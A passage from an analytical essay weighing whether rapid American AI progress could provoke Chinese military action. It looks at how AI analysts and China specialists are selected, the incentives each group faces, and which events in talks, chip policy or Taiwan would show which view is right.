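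Such rankings can be misleading because they leave out models that companies haven't released. One of the two OpenAI models in the July incident was stronger than anything the company had released. China is also well behind in computing power. Zilan Qian, a researcher quoted by Thompson, thinks that Chinese scientists tend to imagine AGI emerging slowly through robots, while Americans imagine software rapidly improving itself. In her view, neither country is well placed to recognise what the other is building. American and other strategists surveyed by the Atlantic Council were split over who will lead in technological innovation in 2036, with 47% expecting the United States to lead and 44% expecting China to.

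A faster shift in power therefore strengthens the AI analysts' argument by making China's past restraint a less reliable guide to its future behaviour, but weakens it by leaving Beijing less time to notice the shift, believe it and prepare an attack. An invasion of Taiwan would take months of visible preparation, while a missile strike on data centres could come much sooner, so a very fast shift makes a strike more plausible than an invasion.

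### Who becomes an AI analyst or a China specialist

Neither group is a random sample, which could produce a disagreement even if everyone is honest. Suppose one in ten security analysts believes that AI will bring a decisive military advantage, and those who believe it are nine times as likely to work on AI. Half of the analysts working on AI would then hold the belief. It would be less common among China specialists, because people who expect AI to determine the future have less reason to spend years learning Chinese.

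Training can reinforce these differences. Sheehan thinks people who work on AI safety have long been drawn to one conclusion about where AI is heading, though he adds that they may be right. Specialists on a country, by contrast, may wrongly expect its leaders to behave as they have before, as many experts on Russia did in early 2022. Thompson reports that people in the AI industry often told him they were not China experts, then defended American AI strategy with claims about China.

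Money and politics also shape this debate. Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying about a race with China comes from technology companies, which gain if governments fear falling behind, though they accept that some of the people involved are sincere. Researchers at Tsinghua CISS, a security centre at a Chinese university, make the related criticism that American talk about existential risk presents Silicon Valley's companies as both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it.

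China specialists have incentives of their own. Scholars may need visas and contacts in Beijing, and those who work in China can't freely contradict the government. Zaklyazminskaya works for a state institute in Russia, which is China's partner. In Washington, Kavanagh's think tank favours military restraint, while other think tanks argue for a stronger defence of Taiwan. These pressures push in different directions, so China specialists as a group don't clearly understate or overstate the risk.

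### Observations that would separate the two views

Another sudden American advance would be the clearest test of these two views, especially if there were public evidence that AI had taken over most AI research at an American company. Analysts who believe in a closing window would expect Beijing to threaten the programme, put forces on alert or urgently seek a deal. Sheehan's account implies that Beijing would spend more on chips, complain about export controls and speed up the adoption of AI in industry.

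Zhou describes publishing model weights, the files needed to run a model, as central to China's approach. If Beijing told its leading labs to stop publishing them and placed their best researchers under military secrecy, the claim that China isn't racing would be much harder to defend. A large rise in sales of Chinese AI abroad would better fit the kind of competition Di describes.

The two governments' new talks on AI offer a third test. In September they agreed on a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). jacquesthibs reports that after meeting Xi again in November, Trump said they would create "joint guardrails", and that Bessent said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. If Beijing fears an American superintelligence, it should soon ask for inspections of data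 centres and limits on training. If the talks stay on disaster relief and public health, it probably has other priorities.

The two views imply different timing for pressure on Taiwan. China specialists would expect it to rise and fall with Taiwanese elections, American arms sales and the condition of China's army. If AI is the main cause, pressure should instead rise after large American advances or new limits on chips, even when Taiwanese politics is quiet. Pressure in January 2028 would be hard to attribute to either cause, because Taiwan votes that month and Kokotajlo expects AI to be close to automating its own research by then.
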